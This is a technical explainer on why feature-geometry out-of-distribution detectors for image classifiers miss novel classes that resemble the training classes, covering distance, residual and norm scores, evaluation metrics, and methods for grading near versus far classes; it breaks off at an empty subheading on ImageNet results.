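# Why feature-geometry detectors miss novel classes that resemble the training classes

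## What the detectors measure and which inputs count as near

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they always output one of their training classes, whatever the image shows. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird, dog and truck. A network trained on it has no label for wolves, so when given a wolf photograph from CIFAR-100, a companion set with a hundred other classes, it returns one of its ten classes, most likely dog. It also returns one of the ten when given a house number from SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs.

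A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$ that is higher for less familiar inputs, and rejects the input when the score reaches a threshold. Many detectors compute this score from the trained classifier's internal features, without further training. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance, a popular score of this type, was highly effective when the unfamiliar inputs looked nothing like the training data, as with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It often failed when the novel classes resembled the training classes, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

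### Which inputs count as near

An in-distribution (ID) input, such as a held-out CIFAR-10 test image, comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another distribution, and in most work on classifiers that means its class is missing from the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Both distributions are over pairs of an image and its label. A car is therefore OOD for a dataset of animals, however much the picture resembles an animal, because no image there has the label "car". A detector receives only the image, so it has to judge whether an input is OOD without the label.

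A new input can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a model trained on cats and dogs has to label an airplane. Covariate shift changes style, quality or setting without changing the class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving from natural photographs to cartoon versions. A blurry dog is still a dog, so Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution. A related concept is the spurious feature, a property that tends to occur with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. If most training photographs of ships show open water, water is a spurious feature for "ship", and a ship in dry dock lacks it.

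Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes in meaning or appearance, unlike far-OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection) in the near group because these images also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The far group holds handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level image statistics. Zhang and colleagues first removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

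The boundary between near and far is not fully settled. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious covariate shift. Under that definition, a detector that succeeds on images of house numbers may be detecting their style as much as their novelty. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to separate near from far clearly by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by how badly detectors did on them and called the harder ones near. A gap between near and far scores on ImageNet is therefore partly a product of the sorting.

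### Penultimate features and neural collapse

In a deep classifier, all the layers before the last turn the image into a vector $h$, typically of several hundred numbers, called the penultimate features. The last layer is linear and computes a logit $\ell_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$ for each class $c$, where $w_c$ is a weight vector and $b_c$ is a bias. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

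The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average penultimate feature of the training examples in class $c$. The average over all training examples is $\mu_G$, and the centred class mean is $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$. If every class has the same number of examples, the $C$ centred means sum to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. This span is the class-mean subspace. For CIFAR-10 it has at most nine dimensions, which leaves most of the feature space outside it.

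Training gives these means a very regular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, and went on training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four trends, which they named neural collapse, appeared together:

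- NC1: features gather at their class means. The within-class covariance, $\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$, where $h_{i,c}$ is the feature of the $i$-th example in class $c$, shrinks towards zero.
- NC2: the centred means become equally long and equally spaced in angle. For any two classes $c \neq c'$, $\|m_c\| - \|m_{c'}\| \to 0$ and $\cos(m_c, m_{c'}) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$.
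- NC3: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred means. If $M$ is the matrix with columns $m_c$ and $W$ the matrix with rows $w_c^\top$, then $W^\top/\|W\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
- NC4: the prediction comes to agree with the nearest class mean, $\arg\max_c (w_c^\top h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$.

The value $-1/(C-1)$ in NC2 follows from the centring. Vectors of equal length that sum to zero cannot all be at right angles to each other. For ten classes, the widest equal spacing has a cosine of $-1/9$, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. For a thousand classes, the angle is almost exactly 90 degrees.

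The four statements describe limits that real networks only approach, and Papyan and colleagues measured movement towards them during training. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, note that finite data and ordinary training rarely produce perfect collapse, and that sometimes the feature space has too few dimensions for it. Spacing $C$ means equally requires at least $C-1$ dimensions, but the ViT-B image transformer has only 768 features for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Kim and Yoon therefore make a weaker assumption, that every in-distribution feature lies within some radius of its class mean and that this radius is less than half the distance between two means. Even this assumption must hold for new images as well as training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse of a ResNet-18, a small standard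 network, on its CIFAR-10 training images did not carry over to test images.

All four properties describe only the classes in the training set, so they don't constrain the features of a novel class such as wolf. Each geometric score adds its own assumption about those features.

### Distance to the nearest class mean

The simplest such assumption is that a novel class lands far from every class mean. The Euclidean version of the score is

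$$S_{\text{Euc}}(x) = \min_c \|h - \mu_c\|^2 .$$

It helps to split the centred feature into a part $p$ inside the class-mean subspace and a part $r$ at right angles to it, so that $h - \mu_G = p + r$. If all centred means have the same length $R$, as NC2 has it, the score becomes

$$S_{\text{Euc}}(x) = \|r\|^2 + \|p\|^2 - 2\max_c p^\top m_c + R^2 .$$

A feature can thus score high by leaving the subspace, which makes $r$ large, by pointing away from every class mean within it, or by overshooting the nearest mean. A detector misses a wolf if the wolf's feature stays close to the subspace and the feature's inner part is near the mean for dogs.

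Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, although features of one class may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features around their own class means, pooled over all classes. The inverse divides each direction by its within-class variance. Suppose the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. A feature 2 units from the mean along the first axis scores $4/4 = 1$, while a feature only 1 unit away along the second scores $1/0.25 = 4$. Euclidean distance would rank them the other way round.

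The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance. Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this. Up to a constant, the log-density of such a Gaussian is

$$-\tfrac12 h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. The rest is linear in $h$, which is the form of a network's last layer. Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier (one that turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total). But a good softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

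Picking the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the original network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence about the borders between known classes, but weaker evidence about detection. The term $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ grows as a feature moves away from all the classes at once, but it cancels when classes are compared, so classification accuracy cannot test it.

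More direct evidence came from a detection test with Tiny ImageNet as the novel data, where the Mahalanobis score beat both the Euclidean score and the largest class probability. Lee and colleagues' full method also perturbs each input slightly and combines scores from several layers, so its published results don't come from the penultimate-layer formula alone. Ren and colleagues later proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts from each class distance the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

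At exact neural collapse, $\Sigma$ would be zero and have no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is defined only because networks stop short of full collapse. If test features spread more widely than training features, as the ResNet-18 result suggests, a threshold chosen on the training images would reject too many familiar inputs. Partly for this reason, detector designers usually set the threshold on held-out images.

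### The part outside the principal subspace

Another family of scores ignores the individual classes and asks only whether a feature leaves the region of feature space that training images occupy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built their detector on such a residual, in these steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to $o = -(W^\top)^+ b$, where $W$ now has the class weight vectors as its columns and $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse. In the new coordinates the logits need no bias term.
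2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix $X$ and find the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace $P$.
3. For a new input, remove the part of the shifted feature that lies in $P$ and take the length of the rest:

$$S_{\text{Res}}(x) = \| (h-o)^{P^\perp} \| .$$

The assumption is that meaningful features lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and that those of OOD inputs extend outside it. The subspace's dimension, $D$, is a matter of choice. *In or Out?* (2023), a critical study of ImageNet benchmarks, set $D$ to 1,000 for feature spaces of 2,048 dimensions or more, to 512 for those between 768 and 2,048, and to half the dimensions for anything smaller. Under that rule, a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features would keep 256 directions, far more than the nine that its class means can span. The principal subspace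 therefore differs from the class-mean subspace, and a feature may lie in one but outside the other.

NuSA, an older score that Wang and colleagues discuss, is more closely related to the class-mean subspace. It measures the share of a feature's length that lies in the span of the classifier's weight vectors, $\|h^{W}\|/\|h\|$ in the shifted coordinates. A low share is a sign of novelty. The part of the feature outside this span has no effect on the logits. By NC3, the span of the weights approaches the span of the centred means during training, so for a well-collapsed network NuSA roughly tests whether a feature lies outside the class-mean subspace.

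Neither score registers which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues blame this for their weaker results on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs where fine differences matter. Their remedy is to treat the residual as the logit of an extra, "unknown" class. They multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that its average over training images equals the average largest logit, and then take the softmax probability of the extra class:

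$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha S_{\text{Res}}(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{\ell_c} + e^{\alpha S_{\text{Res}}(x)}} .$$

This ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha S_{\text{Res}}(x) - \ln\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$. A large residual raises the score and large logits lower it, so the detector misses a novel image that produces a small residual and a large logit.

### The length of the feature vector

The norm score uses nothing but length. With the sign turned so that higher means less familiar,

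$$S_{\text{norm}}(x) = -\|h\|_2 .$$

A feature-norm detector assumes that novel inputs land close to the origin. In many networks each feature passes through a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, so a positive value indicates that some learned pattern is present. *T2FNorm* (2023) argues that an unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns and therefore yields a shorter vector, and reports that in-distribution inputs generally do have larger norms. Training also favours long vectors for the training classes, because logits are dot products with the feature vector. Once the network classifies an image correctly, a longer vector widens the right class's lead and lowers the loss. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also cites this effect, but cautions that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate the network's filters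 too. Neither argument implies that only the training classes produce strong activations. A network trained on dogs may respond strongly to a wolf, which also has fur, ears and a muzzle.

Feature length also affects distance scores, sometimes with the opposite effect. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein plotted feature norm against Mahalanobis score for SwinV2-B, an image transformer. The score increased with the norm for both in-distribution and OOD images. Many of the OOD images had short feature vectors, so they got low scores and were mistaken for in-distribution images. The norm score would have flagged them. To correct the distance score, Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to length one before computing the distance, which removes the information the norm score uses.

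The two scores may have different origins. The norm score measures from the zero vector of the raw feature space, neural collapse describes distances from the global mean, and ViM uses another origin, $o$.

### Baselines from the classifier's own outputs

Feature scores have to justify themselves against two simpler ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability,

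$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{\ell_k}},$$

and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. The probability itself is a poor guide to whether the network is right. Random noise fed to their digit classifier drew an average top probability of 91%. But detection needs only an ordering, and familiar images tended to draw higher values still.

This baseline becomes less reliable as the number of classes grows. If several classes look alike, the network may split its probability among them for an ordinary training image, which then appears unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed using the maximum logit, $\max_c \ell_c$, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so logits of 10, 9 and 9 give the same top probability, about 58%, as logits of 2, 1 and 1. Yet the first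 set may come from a clear photograph of one of three similar classes, and the second from something that barely activates the network. The maximum logit is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it separates them. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between the two baselines on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, but the maximum logit did better on ImageNet and on a large set of scenes.

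Both baselines use less of the feature than the geometric scores do, because the logits don't depend on the component of the feature outside the span of the weight vectors. This extra information is the reason to use feature geometry, provided that novel classes differ from known ones in that component.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Papers on these detectors often report two measures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution input. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

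Suppose two detectors, A and B, each give twenty CIFAR-10 test images the scores 1 through 20, one score per image. Five novel images make a hundred pairs with these familiar ones, so the AUROC, as a percentage, is the number of pairs in which the novel image scores higher. To accept 95% of the familiar images, a detector must accept every score up to 19.

| Novel images | Detector | Their scores | AUROC | FPR@95 |
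|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | A | 18.5, 23.5, 25.5, 27.5, 30.5 | 98% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 images | A | 8.5, 12.5, 16.5, 18.5, 24.5 | 74% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 images | B | 4.5, 10.5, 21.5, 22.5, 23.5 | 74% | 40% |

In the second row, the five novel images outscore 8, 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the familiar ones, so the novel image scores higher in 74 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. Four of the five fall below the threshold, so detector A lets 80% of them through, and this is its FPR@95. Detector B has the same AUROC but lets through half as many, because its errors are fewer and more severe. The two metrics can differ in this way because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR@95 depends on only one.

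Papers define FPR@95 differently. Lee and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above (they report its complement, the share of OOD inputs rejected). Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the novel ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but FPR@95 is not. To catch all five CIFAR-100 images in the table, detector A would have to reject 12 of the 20 familiar images and detector B would have to reject 16. A therefore does better under Zhang and colleagues' convention, with an FPR@95 of 60% against 80% for B, whereas B did better under the other.

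## How the difficulty of a novel class is graded

"Near" and "far" usually describe whole datasets, but the classes within one dataset can vary widely in difficulty. CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset for a CIFAR-10 classifier, contains leopards, which look somewhat like the training classes cat and dog, but also oak trees, which look like none of the ten training classes. An average over the whole dataset hides this difference. Researchers have therefore tried to grade novel classes more finely, using class counts, class trees, visible traits and the outputs of neural networks.

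### Openness

An early measure came from open-set recognition, the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Scheirer and colleagues introduced openness in 2013, and it depends only on the number of classes. If a classifier knows $C$ classes and the test adds $U$ unknown ones, a common form is

$$O = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2C}{2C+U}} .$$

Openness is 0 when the test contains no unknown classes and approaches 1 as their number grows. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticised it for ignoring how similar the classes look. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, openness is the same whether the unknown classes are ten kinds of wild cat or ten kinds of tree, even though the wild cats look more like CIFAR-10's cat class.

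Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested how much the number of novel classes matters. They took classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and drew novel classes at random from the larger ImageNet database, first 1,000 and then 10,000. This increase raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59 by the formula above, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. When they kept the number at 1,000 and chose novel classes closer in meaning to the training classes, AUROC fell by 5 to 6 points.

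The small effect is unsurprising given how AUROC is defined. If every novel class has the same number of images, the AUROC for the whole set is the average of the AUROCs for the individual classes. Drawing ten times as many classes from the same pool estimates that average more precisely but does not tend to lower it. Openness is therefore nearly useless as a measure of difficulty for a fixed classifier, though it may still matter when the number of known classes changes, because that changes the classifier.

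### Path distances in the ImageNet tree

ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree of meanings, in which an elephant is also a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. Vaze and colleagues used this tree for the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark, a collection of tests in which the novel classes come in graded sets. They built it as follows:

1. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K served as the known classes. Candidates for novel classes came from the rest of ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full database with about 11,000 classes.
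2. For each candidate $u$ and each known class $c$, they measured the path distance $d(u,c)$, the length of the route through the tree from one to the other. Two classes directly under the same parent are two steps apart.
3. They added up the distances from each candidate to all the known classes, $D_{\text{sum}}(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u,c)$.
4. They sorted the candidates by this total and chose two sets of 1,000 classes, an easy set with large totals and a hard set with small ones.

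Zhang and colleagues later adopted the hard set, under the name SSB-Hard, as a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet.

Step 3 can mislead, because a sum over all known classes may conceal a single close relative. Take two novel classes, P and Q, and only three known classes, with invented distances:

| Novel class | Distances to the known classes | Sum | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 10, 10 | 22 | 2 |
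| Q | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 |

P is probably harder than Q, because P has a sibling among the known classes and Q has no close relative there. One similar known class is enough to cause a mistake in a detector that measures the distance to the nearest class mean. The sum ranks Q as harder because Q's total is smaller.

With 1,000 known classes, a single sibling hardly affects the total. If a candidate lies 15 steps from every known class, its total is 15,000. Moving one known class to a distance of 2 lowers the total by 13, or less than 0.1%. The total mostly reflects how central a candidate is among the known classes. A candidate in a crowded branch gets a low total even if it doesn't closely match any of its neighbours. Broad classes near the root also tend to get low totals, because their paths to all other classes are short.

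The hard set is still harder on average, with a drop of 5 to 6 points. Crowded branches probably also contain more close matches. In the sample photographs that Vaze and colleagues published, the hard classes look much more like their nearest known class than the easy ones do. The sum therefore works better for grading large groups than for explaining why a detector misses a particular class.

### Visible attributes and class names

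For the bird part of the benchmark, Vaze and colleagues graded each novel class by comparing its visible traits with those of only the most similar known class. They used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which contains photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Photographs of one species don't all show the same attributes, because pose, age and sex vary and branches hide parts of the bird, so the grading uses the frequency of each attribute within a species.

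These frequencies form a vector $a_i$ of 312 numbers for species $i$. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and a novel species $u$ is as hard as its best match among the known species:

$$s(u) = \max_{c\ \text{known}} \frac{a_u^\top a_c}{\|a_u\|\,\|a_c\|} .$$

Suppose there were only two attributes, and a known species showed a hooked bill in 60% of its photographs and a yellow breast in 80%. A novel species with frequencies of 80% and 60% would have a similarity of 0.96 to it. A novel species that always had a hooked bill and never a yellow breast would have a similarity of 0.6 and would count as easier.

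Vaze and colleagues then ranked the novel species by $s(u)$ and divided them into easy, medium and hard sets. They tried a million random choices of the known species and kept the one that produced the hardest sets. Results on these birds therefore come from an unusually difficult division of the 200 species.

Cars and aircraft have no such attribute vectors in the benchmark, so the grades come from class names. Each class in Stanford Cars has a make, model, body type and year. A hard novel class differs from a known one only in its year, a medium one shares the make and model but has a different body type, and an easy one shares only the make. In the FGVC-Aircraft dataset, a hard novel class is a new variant within a known family, such as the Airbus A330-300 when the classifier was trained on the A330-200. A medium class belongs to a new family from a known manufacturer, and an easy one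 comes from a new manufacturer.

The sizes below give the number of classes, with test images in brackets.

| Dataset | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Stanford Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | – | 22 (923) |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | – | 1,000 (50,000) |

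Vaze and colleagues merged the medium and hard cars because the two groups were about equally similar to the known cars. They also merged medium and hard in their results for birds and aircraft, so a published score on "hard" birds covers 68 species and 1,995 photographs.

The benchmark is still in use. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a new training method on it at several degrees of semantic shift. The benchmark is useful because the known and novel classes in its bird, car and aircraft sets appear in the same kind of photograph, so a detector can't rely much on differences in style.

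### Confusion log probability

A tree or a list of attributes depends on human judgement about which differences matter. Winkens and colleagues used neural networks to grade difficulty instead. They trained five standard ResNet-34 networks on the known and novel datasets together, with labels for all the classes. They then ran the networks on held-out images of the novel classes and measured how much probability they mistakenly assigned to the known classes.

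If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability that the five networks give to class $k$ for image $x$, and $T$ is a set of novel test images, the confusion log probability (CLP) is

$$\text{CLP}(T) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\ \sum_{k\ \text{known}} c_k(x)\right).$$

A CLP near 0 means that the networks almost always classify the novel images as known classes. Winkens and colleagues give a CLP of −1.93 for leopards and −5.34 for oak trees relative to CIFAR-10. If the logarithm is natural, the networks assigned CIFAR-10 classes about 14.5% of the probability for leopards and 0.5% for oak trees. The set $T$ can contain one class, a whole dataset or a single image.

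Winkens and colleagues report the lowest and highest CLP of any novel class for three common dataset pairs. The last column gives these values as probabilities, again using natural logarithms.

| Known classes | Novel classes | CLP range | Probability given to known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
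| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the least confusable class in CIFAR-100 is almost as distant as the most confusable class of house numbers, so a single AUROC for CIFAR-100, a "near" dataset, combines very hard classes with easy ones. When the classifier is trained on CIFAR-100 and the novel classes come from CIFAR-10, the range of confusability is much narrower. The distance between two datasets therefore also depends on which one the classifier was trained on.

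CLP differs from detection performance because it is measured with networks trained on labelled examples of the novel classes, which the detector's network never had. A high CLP means that the classes are hard to tell apart even after that training. If the CLP is low and a detector still misses the class, the images contain enough information to separate it, so the fault must lie in what the classifier learned or in the score. Pickup trucks and buses are among the pairs with the highest CLP when matched with automobiles and trucks, and Winkens and colleagues could not get a CIFAR-10 model to separate them reliably.

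CLP is useful for grading benchmarks, but it requires labelled images of the novel classes and new networks for every pair of datasets, so it cannot grade the unknown inputs a system receives in use.

### Embedding distance and the sorites paradox

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding whether an input is OOD to the sorites paradox. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, no particular grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They argue that no precise amount of difference makes an image OOD either, so a benchmark should measure the amount of difference instead of labeling each image as OOD or not.

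Part of their argument is about faulty labels. Some benchmarks treat "African bush elephant" as novel although the classifier knows "African elephant", or treat "food" as novel although it knows "corn". An image labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is a known class. Zhang and colleagues removed images with such overlaps, but Long and colleagues object that manual filtering is slow and may introduce personal bias.

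The vagueness of novelty matters less where people have agreed on the categories. A new bird species is new however closely it resembles a known one, which is partly why Vaze and colleagues chose birds, cars and aircraft. New classes in these domains still resemble known ones to varying degrees, so a graded test is useful even if novelty itself is not vague.

Long and colleagues measure the degree of difference with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, or embeddings. An embedding reflects both what an image shows and how it looks, so they first separate the two:

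1. They multiply each embedding $f$ by a matrix $W$ that rotates it without losing information. The first half of the result is the semantic part and the second half the covariate part.
2. They train $W$ on short texts that combine a class name with a style. Changing only the style should move the semantic part less than changing only the class name does, and the reverse should hold for the covariate part.
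3. They apply the same $W$ to images, on the assumption that CLIP arranges images and texts in the same way.
4. For a test image $x$, they take the cosine distance to the closest image in ImageNet-1K, separately for each part:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x'\in\text{ImageNet-1K}} \text{dist}\big(f_{\text{sem}}(x), f_{\text{sem}}(x')\big).$$

Images from the full ImageNet database are then divided into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift, which makes 64 groups. Taking the minimum over training images avoids the problem with sums over the class tree. It also grades each image separately, so an unusual photograph of a leopard can get a different level from a typical one. However, the minimum is sensitive to stray examples, since a single mislabelled training image could make a novel image look familiar.

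Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also use CLIP but grade whole datasets. They compute four distances. Two compare the overall spread of image embeddings in the known and novel datasets, one measures the angle to the nearest known class's average embedding, and one compares novel images with text descriptions of the known classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the datasets into near, mid and far groups.

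A dataset's grade depends on the training set. House numbers are mid-distance from CIFAR-10 and far from Tiny ImageNet, while the grades for textures are reversed. Zhang and colleagues instead count house numbers as far from CIFAR-10. A clustering algorithm sets the boundaries between grades based on the datasets being compared, so adding another dataset could shift them, and "mid" has no fixed meaning outside the comparison.

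### Semantic distance as a predictor of errors

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. For each detector, they averaged the AUROC at each of the eight semantic levels. They then calculated the correlation between AUROC and level, which measures how closely AUROC follows a straight line, and the slope, which is how many points AUROC changes per level. In the table, a minus sign in the last column means AUROC fell as the images became more unusual in style.

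| Detector | Correlation with semantic level | Points per semantic level | Points per covariate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 6.64 | −2.18 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.97 | 5.59 | −1.95 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 3.50 | −1.98 |
| GradNorm | 0.91 | 1.27 | −0.56 |
| RankFeat | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.83 |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to close training features, GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before scoring. The correlations are high partly because they are calculated from eight averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between images. GradNorm's correlation is 0.91 even though its AUROC barely changes. The slopes are more informative. Over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest, they amount to about 39 points for maximum softmax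 probability, 25 for Mahalanobis distance and 6 for RankFeat.

Semantic distance is thus a strong predictor for some detectors and a weak one for others. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract. The grading method may also favour certain detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector has the steepest slope, and it works much like the grading method, but in the classifier's feature space instead of CLIP's.

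On ImageNet, the easy and hard sets of Vaze and colleagues differ by only 5 to 6 points, even though one of their two detectors also used a standard ResNet-50. The gap is probably smaller partly because of the sum over the tree, but the tests also differ in other ways. Long and colleagues grade single images and compare the extreme levels, while each of Vaze and colleagues' sets averages over 1,000 classes.

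Distance in meaning also doesn't always match visual similarity. A biological tree places dolphins with the mammals, far from the sharks they resemble. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for cars, where the order of make, model, type and year may not match how similar the cars look. For example, a new model year can bring a full redesign or no visible change.

Winkens and colleagues list errors made by a CIFAR-10 network with a Mahalanobis-type detector. Ten of its twelve worst mistakes on CIFAR-100 were images it placed closest to "frog", including willow trees, a crab, a lobster and a forest, although no semantic hierarchy puts a willow near a frog. The detector fits a separate Gaussian to each class, so the frog features may have spread widely enough for the frog Gaussian to accept many unrelated images.

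The difficulty of these images also depended on how the network was trained. Winkens and colleagues trained a second network with contrastive training, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image and to separate different images. One of the willow images scored as more familiar than practically all the CIFAR-10 test images with the original network, but less familiar than about 75% of them with the second. The image and its class labels were the same in both cases, so no fixed distance between classes could have predicted the change.

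### Grades that come from the tested model

One way to capture such differences is to grade novel classes by the tested model's confidence on them. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They built a separate benchmark for each classifier, ranking the novel classes by its confidence to form severity levels from 0 to 10, with the highest-confidence classes at level 10.

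Papers with Code's *ImageNet C-OOD (class-out-of-distribution)* gives practical reasons for this. Someone building an entertainment app, where mistakes do little harm, may care most about the middle level. Someone with less tolerance for risk may want to know how the model performs on the classes it is most likely to mistake for training classes, and a fixed list chosen by meaning could leave those out.

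HyperAI's *Classification On Imagenet C Ood Class Out Of*, a table of published results, lists AUROCs for ViT-L/32-384, a large image transformer. With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC falls from 99.6% at level 0 to 96.3% at level 5 and 77.5% at level 10. The choice of score also matters more at the harder levels. The maximum logit beats a score based on randomly switching off parts of the network by 0.1 points at level 0 and 6.3 points at level 10.

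The fall from 99.6% to 77.5% is partly circular as evidence that some classes are inherently harder, because a confidence-based detector misses novel classes that the model classifies with high confidence. Sorting classes by confidence therefore produces an easy group and a hard group, whatever causes the confidence. Grading and testing on the same images would produce a gap even if confidence differed between classes only by chance. Using separate images would remove that chance element, but any lasting quirk of the model would still count as a property of the class.

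Tailored levels also make comparisons between models harder to interpret. Suppose model A is most confident on wolves and model B on tractors, so wolves appear at A's hardest level and tractors at B's. If A reaches 75% at its hardest level and B reaches 80% at its own, we can't tell from those scores which model is better at rejecting wolves. To compare them on wolves, we need to test both on the same list of classes.

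The same circularity occurs in weaker forms elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues grouped ImageNet datasets by detector scores, but they used many detectors, so the result does not depend on any single model's quirks. The networks behind CLP are separate from the tested classifier, but they learn from the same training images and may share some of its blind spots. CLIP has its own training data and its own blind spots. The bird attributes and the ImageNet tree do not depend on any classifier's output, so the grading cannot be the reason a detector does worse on the classes graded as hard.

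## How much detection drops on near-distribution classes

The usual tests for ImageNet classifiers include two near-OOD sets. SSB-Hard contains novel ImageNet classes that are close to the known ones in the class tree. NINCO, short for "no ImageNet class objects", contains 5,879 photographs Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand for *In or Out?*. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs.

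### Near and far results on ImageNet

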